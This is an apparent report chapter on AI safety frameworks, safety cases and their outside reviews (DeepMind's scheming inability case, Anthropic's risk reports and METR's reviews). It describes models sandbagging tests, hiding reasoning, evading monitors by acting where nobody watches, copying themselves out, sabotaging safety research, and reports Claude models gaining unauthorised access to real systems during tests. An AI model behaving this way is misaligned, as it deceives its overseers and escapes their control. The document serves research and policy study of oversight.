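OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier AI framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It argued that once a model reached that level, the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

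OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently over long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The Midas Project reads OpenAI's framework as requiring the safeguards once a model is rated "High" in cybersecurity. If that is right, OpenAI's own rating would nearly decide the case. OpenAI reads the requirement as depending on a measurement of autonomy, for which the field has no agreed test. A court would have to interpret a technical document that the accused company wrote, with no official version from a regulator to compare it with.

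SB 53 excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but this defence does not cover a developer that breaks its own framework, so an honest misreading of the framework could still be a violation. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the law worked as written but allowed a release without safeguards that many readers of the framework would have expected. The dispute also shows the value of publication, because the Midas Project needed a public framework and a system card to make its comparison.

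The framework could easily have stated a clearer rule, such as requiring the safeguards for any model that reaches "High" in cybersecurity unless a named test shows that it cannot work unaided for more than a set number of hours. New York requires detail, which gives its regulator a reason to insist on this kind of wording, and the regulator may be able to use its rulemaking power to request the frameworks directly.

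### Who should set the bar

Supporters of letting developers write their own safety frameworks call the approach "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) argues that detailed rules set now may soon be wrong, but that waiting leaves the public unprotected. SB 53 lets developers, which have much of the technical knowledge, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while governments check the claims and learn what later laws should require.

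The biological weapons example supports part of this argument. In 2023, a legislator could hardly have written a good test for how much a model helps a novice, and a fixed list of questions would soon have been out of date. A published framework also commits the developer in advance, like Orvessa's dated limit, unless the developer rewrites the framework just before the release.

The objection is that a developer under commercial pressure decides how much danger is acceptable. The penalties can make this worse because lawyers will tend to prefer a promise to "consider appropriate measures", which is almost impossible to break, over a promise to pause at a precise threshold. Public criticism and competition for customers encourage firms to make more precise commitments, but the low scores for frameworks suggest that these pressures were weak, at least before the laws applied.

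The objection is more serious if nobody checks developers' claims. California receives incident reports and summaries of in-house risks, but SB 53 does not provide for an official to test a model or demand the full results behind a system card, so the state largely has to trust developers. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits.

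The EU code comes closer to setting a minimum safety baseline. Developers still choose their own limits, but they have to justify them, add a safety margin and, in most cases, allow outside testing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, assessed the text of the safety chapter, not its results, and judged that it set a minimum far beyond industry practice at the time. The AI Office needs enough skilled staff to challenge a well-written Model Report, and the code's chairs recommended 100 people for the office's safety unit alone.

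A regulator could also narrow the range of acceptable limits without writing every test itself. After reading a dozen Model Reports, the AI Office might find that most developers add safeguards when a model doubles a novice's chance of success with a biological weapon. It could then require any developer with a higher limit to give a specific reason. To do something similar, California would have to change its law to obtain the underlying results, because the published summaries need not contain the numbers.

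## How a safety case is built and reviewed: Google DeepMind's example

The EU code requires a developer to justify in detail why it accepts a model's risks. Engineers in other industries write such justifications as safety cases. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026, Stephen Barrett and colleagues from outside the company published a long critique of that safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

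### From nuclear plants to language models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces how other industries followed after their own disasters. Offshore oil and gas adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident. In each case the regulator stopped prescribing every measure and set goals instead, and operators had to show how they would meet them. The regulators changed their approach because operators knew their own plants best and detailed rules tended to lag behind the technology.

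There is little hard evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible rather than because studies have shown that they prevent accidents. They also cite the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork.

Researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research priority the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues.

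The method does not transfer easily to AI. Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft engineers build to a specification and can analyse how each part might fail, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. AI safety cases therefore rely heavily on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues think these tests are not enough. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it stayed in the air during tests.

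### Three kinds of argument

A safety case is often drawn as a tree, with the top claim at the root, supporting claims branching off below it, and evidence at the ends of the branches. Each fork has an argument for why the lower claims are enough to establish the one above.

For a dangerous ability, a developer can argue in three main ways.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Typical evidence | What would undermine it |
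|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause the harm | The model fails at relevant tasks | Tests that miss an ability |
| Safeguards (or control) | The model could cause the harm, but measures around it prevent this | Tests of those measures | Measures that work less well in use than in tests |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but will not | Studies of how it behaves and why | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |

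Caldmere's payment service, which blocks every release without a handler's approval, would support a safeguards argument. An inability argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to know anything about the model's goals, but it stops holding once a new model, or a better way of using the old one, provides the missing ability. A trustworthiness argument could last longer, but it requires the developer to know why a model behaves as it does, which is much harder to establish than whether it passed a test.

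### Writing a case for the billing chatbot

The telephone company could write a small safety case for its billing chatbot in seven steps.

| Step | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | The case supports a decision to run the chatbot for six months. It covers leaks between accounts, but not stolen passwords or wrong advice. |
| System description | The rented model and its version, its instructions, the database server, the saved transcripts and the staff who can search them |
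| Hazards | The chatbot shows one customer's address or call history to another |
| Claims | One top claim and five supporting claims |
| Evidence | The 500 attempts to extract data, a review of the server's code, a list of all connections, the version log |
| Defeaters | Support staff might paste part of one customer's transcript into another customer's chat |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A confirmed leak, a new data connection, a new model version, or the end of the six months |

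The top claim is that the chatbot will not show one account's records to anyone logged in to another account. The company supports it with five claims:

1. The chatbot can obtain account records only from the database server.
2. The server returns only the records of the logged-in account.
3. No saved transcript can enter another customer's chat.
4. The version in use is the version that the evidence describes.
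5. There is no other way for the chatbot to show a stranger's records.

The system description has to come before the claims. A company that started with the claims might consider the database but forget the transcripts, and the finished case would still look complete.

The defeater about support staff casts doubt on claim 3. If the company investigates and finds that the software already prevents such pasting, the doubt is resolved. If the software allows it, the company could change the software or narrow the top claim. It could also accept the remaining risk if a named manager signs for it.

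The conditions for withdrawal need to be events that somebody will notice. "If the chatbot becomes unsafe" would be useless, because the company would only know to check the chatbot's safety if it already knew the chatbot was unsafe. The release of a new model version is a better condition, although the company depends on its supplier to announce it.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose that the company's reviewers are 98 percent confident in each of the five claims. If all five are true, the top claim must be true as well, so the top claim can be false only if at least one of the five is false. The probability of that is no greater than the sum of the separate doubts:

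doubt about the top claim ≤ 2% + 2% + 2% + 2% + 2% = 10%

When each of five claims has a 2 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false depends on how the possible errors overlap. If no two claims could be false together, it is 10 percent. If the errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 percent. If a single mistake, such as an outdated system diagram, would make all five false and nothing else could make any of them false, it is only 2 percent.

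In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied this "sum of doubts" method to a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. They describe independence as one of the method's assumptions, but the upper limit on total doubt holds without it. Their fragment had seven parts, all of which had to be true, and a full safety case has many more. To reach 95 percent confidence overall, they needed about 99.3 percent in every part, because 5 percent of doubt divided by seven is about 0.7 percent. When they tried confidence levels of 60, 80 and 90 percent for the three claims that rested directly on evidence, and allowed for some doubt about the reasoning, the guaranteed confidence fell to zero.

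These totals are easy to misuse. The inputs are people's judgements, and a thorough case gets a lower score than a careless one because it lists more claims. The telephone company could cut its stated doubt from 10 to 8 percent by deleting claim 5, but that would only hide the possibility of a forgotten route. The method is more useful for deciding where to work next. If reviewers have 1 percent doubt about each of four claims and 15 percent about the transcripts, the company should look into the transcripts before running another 500 attacks on the database.

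### Assurance 2.0

The April 2026 reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed to make safety cases more rigorous. They want each step of reasoning to be deductive, which means that the lower claims, if true, guarantee the one above. In many existing cases, the lower claims only make it likely. To make such a step deductive, the writer usually has to add a "side claim", such as the company's claim 5. The side claim needs its own evidence and gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

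*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) summarises the method as positive, negative and residual perspectives. The case's writers first build a sound argument. They and their reviewers then search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), and finally someone judges the remaining doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, for example if the telephone company discovered that its testers had attacked last year's version of the chatbot. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer's screenshot of a stranger's bill.

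A case meets Bloomfield and Rushby's standard when its writers have dealt with every doubt they could find and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some uncertainty always remains, but someone must have examined it and made a conscious decision about it. Because writers tend to look for support for their case, Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend a "countercase", a safety case for the opposite conclusion.

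### DeepMind's argument about scheming

DeepMind's case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Two abilities are central to the case, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without the developer's oversight detecting it, and DeepMind set the relevant level at that of the most capable humans. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is operating, and its ability to use that knowledge. DeepMind set the relevant level for this ability at "basic".

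The case does not depend on Gemini's goals. DeepMind assumed that the model might be misaligned, meaning that it might have goals its developer did not intend, and argued that it still could not do severe harm when used inside the company. In simplified form, let H stand for "the model can cause severe harm through scheming", S for "the model has top human-level stealth" and A for "the model has basic situational awareness". The argument is then:

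Premise 1: H → (S and A)

Premise 2: not S, or not A

Conclusion: not H

In words, severe harm would require both abilities, and the model lacks at least one, so it cannot cause severe harm. This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If the model could cause severe harm, it would have both abilities by premise 1, which would contradict premise 2.

The logic therefore leaves only the premises open to dispute. To support premise 1, DeepMind cited other researchers and its own threat analysis. For premise 2, it ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on both.

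The advantage of this structure is that premise 2 still holds if the tests are wrong about one of the two abilities. Suppose a reader thinks that, despite the tests, there is a 20 percent chance that the model has enough stealth and a 20 percent chance that it has enough situational awareness. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is only 4 percent. If the reader also has 10 percent doubt about premise 1, their doubt about the conclusion is at most 14 percent.

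But both sets of tests could have failed for the same reason, for instance if the testers did not get the model to show its full abilities. In the worst case, the chance that the model has both abilities would then be 20 percent, and total doubt could reach 30 percent.

### What the outside review found

The review team had six members, who each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They read the case separately before discussing it, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how harm could arise, weighed the test evidence and wrote three countercases. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the natural bias of a case's writers.

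**Undefined harm.** DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that, without social consensus on a threshold, DeepMind had to specify the harm it was ruling out. They used their own threshold of a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Without a threshold, nobody can judge how strong the evidence has to be or whether a past accident counts as an example.

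**The safety case did not describe the system.** The reviewers could not tell whether it covered only the model or also its tools, memory and supporting software. A model with tools and stored notes can do things that the same model cannot do in a short test. DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment", but did not specify whether that meant its own staff or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

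**Validity period.** DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. It did not name any measurable change that would end this period sooner. Meanwhile, the company was working to improve planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but also weaken premise 2. The telephone company's case has a similar time limit, but it expires immediately if there is a new model version.

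The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted in its paper. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing those ten. But Assurance 2.0 requires more than naming defeaters, and DeepMind did not estimate the risk that each one left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

### Two software failures and the first premise

Premise 1 depends on a comparison with people. DeepMind claimed that humans under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that only the most skilled could sabotage the company without being caught. It reasoned that if AI systems face similar oversight, a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do the same. DeepMind labelled its evidence for the claim about humans "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had worked in the past.

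The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

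In both cases, staff with authorised access made a change without needing to hide it, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it. DeepMind claimed that humans under such oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, so one clear counterexample, such as CrowdStrike, refutes the claim as worded. Knight Capital is a weaker counterexample because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but it shows how quickly ordinary controls can fail.

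The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and it does not mention scheming. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that it had chosen this broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. An accident that got past oversight is directly relevant to that assumption. DeepMind could answer that these incidents were accidents and its case is about deliberate, covert harm, but that would defend only a narrower version of the argument.

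Google's controls may also be better than CrowdStrike's were, but readers cannot tell because DeepMind did not describe Google's controls. The two failures remove DeepMind's main reason for believing that a model could not cause severe harm without much stealth, though they do not prove that it could.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires both abilities. People might give a model information that it could not have worked out alone, so a lack of situational awareness would offer little protection. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks *both* abilities. That argument would also be valid, and its first premise would be easier to defend, but it would need stronger test results. With the earlier 20 percent doubts, the doubt about the second premise, that the model lacks both abilities, could be as high as 40 percent.

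### How much the tests support

To weigh evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely a result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure that they discuss is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where e is the evidence and c is the claim. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

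For example, one claim is that Gemini lacks basic situational awareness, and the evidence is that it failed the tests. Suppose a model without this ability would fail 95 percent of the time. A model with it might also fail, because it used the tools badly, gave up early or deliberately underperformed. If that happened 60 percent of the time, the measure would be 0.35 / 1.55, or about 0.23, and someone who started at even odds would end up only 61 percent confident in the claim. If it happened just 5 percent of the time, the measure would be 0.9 and they would end up 95 percent confident.

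The reviewers considered numbers like these too subjective to publish. They instead rated the tests as *moderate* support for the claim that the model does badly on DeepMind's tasks, and only *weak* support for the claim that it lacks these abilities in real use.

Their main reason was that the tests were less varied than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were versions of one problem, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven. Of the five stealth tests, they found two informative, while another two were weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. The human results that DeepMind used for comparison came from very few people.

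The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model. This is a serious problem for any inability argument, because a model that recognised the tests could make itself look less capable than it was. The reviewers wanted "proof" that this had not happened, but it is hard to see what would count as proof. More realistically, a developer could show that it had tried several ways to bring out the model's full abilities and got consistent results.

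### DeepMind's response and the fairness of the review

DeepMind explained its intended top claim to the reviewers before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. It does not appear to have published a reply. METR had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's frontier AI framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. Lacking the kind of hazard log a nuclear plant keeps is a minor fault in a research paper, but leaving "severe harm" undefined is a problem in either kind of document.

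The reviewers also had a stake in the method, since one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create Assurance 2.0. Some of their complaints are about its rules for drawing and labelling arguments, but their points about the definition of harm, the system description and CrowdStrike don't depend on those rules. They also praised the case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and this explicitness gave them much more to criticise than a vaguer document would have. They wrote that the gaps in the case reflect the state of the field.

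Members of the review team noticed many of the problems on their first reading. If they had been in closer contact with the developer, they could have returned the case early and asked for the missing definitions. Instead, they spent part of the four person-months building their own system model and harm threshold. A developer could save its reviewers much of this work by stating which decision the case informs, which model version and setting it covers, and which results would change the decision.

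In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues went further and argued that DeepMind's inability case was really a safeguards case, because premise 1 depends on Google's oversight. A customer who rents the model does not get that oversight, so the conclusion would not apply to the customer's system. They also expected inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models, citing the abilities OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would then have to argue from safeguards or trustworthiness. Barrett and colleagues knew of no published component safety case based on the model being aligned.

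### When a polished case hides poor understanding

A good safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it without understanding it. That is no longer true if a language model wrote most of the text, and the same applies to suppliers' answers to questionnaires. Human writers can also make a weak case look coherent by leaving out awkward facts or dissenting experts, which Barrett and colleagues call "pathological coherence".

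According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the broader complaint that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that developing a case alongside the system, as they recommend, is itself a way of collecting that evidence. Both views count against writing a case the week before a launch, when the conclusion is already settled.

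Barrett and colleagues suggest testing whether the person who makes the decision understands the safety case. An executive should be able to explain the argument in her own words, trace how the evidence supports the main claims and predict what would follow if one result were wrong. She should also be able to raise a plausible objection and describe how the case would need to change to answer it. Exercises could include defending the case without help from AI and finding the mistake in a convincing but faulty analysis that an AI system produced.

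A reviewer of DeepMind's safety case could ask the executive what would happen to the conclusion if Gemini turned out to have basic situational awareness. The correct answer is that the conclusion would then depend entirely on the stealth tests. Someone who had read only the summary might say that the case would collapse or that nothing would change.

An executive cannot check everything personally, so the proposal allows her to rely on experts if she records where she does so and why she trusts them. Barrett and colleagues designed these tests for their fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. Preparing the tests was already useful, because team members who had worked on the safety analysis found gaps in their own understanding of it.

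AI can also supply the probability estimates in a safety case. In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the panel of experts who make these estimates. This procedure is easier to repeat than a meeting of human experts, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The problem is worse if a developer uses the model under assessment to draft the case, run the tests or summarise the logs, because those records then come partly from the system whose safety is in question. A reviewer needs some other way to check them before counting them as evidence.

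## A developer's risk report and its outside review: Anthropic and METR

Anthropic has shown the nonprofit METR some of the unpublished evidence behind its risk reports, whereas the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked from a published paper. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports in 2026 and agreed that the risks it examined were low, but it twice found Anthropic's evidence too weak to establish this.

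### From safeguard levels to risk reports

The risk reports are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework dating from September 2023. Under the early versions, a model that reached a defined level of dangerous capability needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level Standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version of this kind, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels.

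On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) replaced the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a third version, a complete rewrite. The current version, 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI systems that could do the work of a top research team, for example, it recommends that every frontier developer have security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and improve its tests of its models and safeguards.

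Anthropic sets out its goals for this work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It publicly grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as binding. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of them, including launching the security research projects.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a system card with each new model. In the risk report, it must explain how its models' capabilities, the ways the models could cause harm and its safeguards relate to each other. It must then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

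The policy requires an outside review only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. For the August 2026 report, Anthropic had not concluded that any model crossed the threshold and the trust did not request a review, so the policy did not require METR's reviews of that report.

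### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, that the earlier policy committed Anthropic to pausing if the required safeguards were not ready. Critics object that Anthropic dropped this promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. Commercial pressure is the main reason a developer would want to break such a promise, so an exception for competition removes much of its value. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that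 a developer should honour its thresholds even when it thinks a particular case should not count. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a decision is pending.

The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of all competitors with a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances but does not promise to.

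Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. But a firm promise to pause also gives managers a reason to pay for safeguards early, because the next model would have to wait for any that were late. The new policy probably describes more accurately what Anthropic would do, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

Anthropic's policy defines catastrophic risk as a threat to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. This threshold is far higher than the 50 deaths or injuries in California's SB 53, which Anthropic addresses in separate compliance documents. A model could therefore contribute to a serious accident without much effect on a rating of "low".

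### What the August 2026 report covers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. Its coverage date is 15 July, and Anthropic published it on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The policy allows up to 30 days between the two dates, and Anthropic used all 30. Anthropic may add later information but does not guarantee that this information is complete.

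The misalignment assessment focuses on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic uses Model 2 only internally and considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. System cards don't normally describe models that aren't publicly released. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely and first tried it in parts of the company with better controls.

The report considers three threat models, or accounts of how catastrophic harm could happen. The first is misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to make a later catastrophe more likely. The second is automated research that speeds up technology so much that the balance of power shifts or people lose control. The third is help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the report doesn't include cyberattacks as a fourth.

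Anthropic describes eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively undermine it. It could plant flaws in code or training data to help later models, copy itself to outside computers, or run inside Anthropic without permission. It could also sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

### Eight claims and a sum

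Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment depends on eight numbered claims.

| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely |
| 4 | The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low |
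| 5 | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low |

Covert capabilities are abilities to get around oversight without leaving evidence. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists. It is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or tests should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it occurs only in conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss.

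Anthropic divides the risk from naturally arising misalignment into three parts: known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent. For each part,

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

For known misalignment, the first factor is high by definition, so Anthropic relies on low expected harm (Claim 2) and on its safeguards (Claim 5). Unknown pervasive misalignment could do enormous harm, and Anthropic has only modest confidence in stopping it (Claim 6), so its argument depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely (Claim 3). Anthropic uses Claims 4 and 5 to argue that the risk from context-dependent misalignment is low, and Claim 7 to argue that little risk lies outside the eight pathways. Claim 8 covers misalignment that a person or an AI system has caused deliberately. The total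 risk is the sum of these parts, so it is low if they are all low.

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Anthropic mostly describes them in words. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 percent chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and that safeguards would fail to prevent half of the harm. The product is 0.5 percent of the possible harm. If Claim 1 is false and models can act covertly, tests are more likely to have missed the misalignment and safeguards are less likely to prevent the harm. Raising the two figures to 5 percent and 90 percent makes the product 4.5 percent, nine times as much. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail if Claim 1 were false.

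### Where the claims are open to attack

Anthropic supports Claim 1 with tests in which its models were poor at hiding what they were doing. The models struggled to reason without writing down the steps, omit things from their written reasoning, disguise their actions or misbehave only on selected occasions. As with DeepMind's tests, a model might have done badly on purpose.

Training can also make the written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Mowshowitz points to Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does.

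Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to produce misalignment, the training of the current models, and its alignment assessment. It considers pervasive misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds, "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, and "very unlikely" on all four together. Combining the arguments this way is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But if models can hide their behaviour, the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment could both be misleading.

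Part of the case for Claim 5 is that a model would have to try many times to cause catastrophic harm, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring caught 20 percent of attempts at random, the chance of catching at least one of ten would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. But if a model could work out which activities nobody monitors, it might make all ten attempts there, and the chance of catching any of them could be close to zero.

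Claim 6 is harder to defend. If misalignment is pervasive and still unknown, Anthropic's oversight has already missed it, so it seems strange to rely on the same oversight to limit the harm. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 for this reason, though he notes that "somewhat likely" is a weak assertion.

He also rejects Claim 7, because Anthropic prepared defences specifically for the eight pathways it had listed. Success against those pathways would therefore not be good evidence about other dangers, much as a benchmark score means less if a model has trained on the questions.

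Anthropic itself lists four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and they may have context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find and more harmful than expected. In each of these three cases, a dangerous model could produce reassuring results. The fourth limitation is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude objected that training might have fitted the models to the alignment assessment. The objection was useful, but Claude's approval would have been weak evidence because the review was about Claude models.

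### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred during tests of hacking ability built by an outside partner. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July.

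In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that it had missed some of the tests with internet access. One of these contained the fourth case, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. These incidents are relevant to Claim 5 because Anthropic took about seven months to notice the earliest one. They also show why someone outside the team should ask for the raw records, since the request can uncover missed cases even before that person reads any of them.

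Mowshowitz argues that the overall risk could not be rated "very low", because Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" and the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He would lean towards "medium". He knows of no strict definition of these ratings, so readers can learn more from how a rating changes between reports than from the rating itself.

In the August report, Anthropic also revised its February rating for biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that block a model from helping with such weapons, did not run on 133 million contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Readers of the February report had no way to find this fault, but an auditor who checked a sample of contractors' chats for the classifier's record of each one would almost certainly have found it.

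Anthropic itself disclosed the fault, along with several mistakes in training. Mowshowitz had expected at least as many errors but had not expected the company to reveal all of them, so the report moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic.

### What METR could see and publish

METR has commented on Anthropic's risk assessments since a pilot report in 2025. For that report, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, again with access to an unredacted version. It then published three reviews of sections of Anthropic's regular risk reports.

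| Review | Section | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report and some unpublished material | The risk was very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | The risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
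| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | A private version and extensive unpublished data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

For the October review, Anthropic had the right to redact any part or to stop publication altogether. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. The right to stop publication matters even when it isn't used, because the public sees only the reviews that the company allows. For the November review, Anthropic could redact unpublished information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted information.

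In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) presented the October conclusion as METR's best guess. They attributed the low risk more to the models' limits than to safeguards or alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

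This is largely an inability argument, so it weakens as models become more capable. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. They also tested its research skill rather than its ability to deceive an overseer.

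### A conclusion can be true without adequate support

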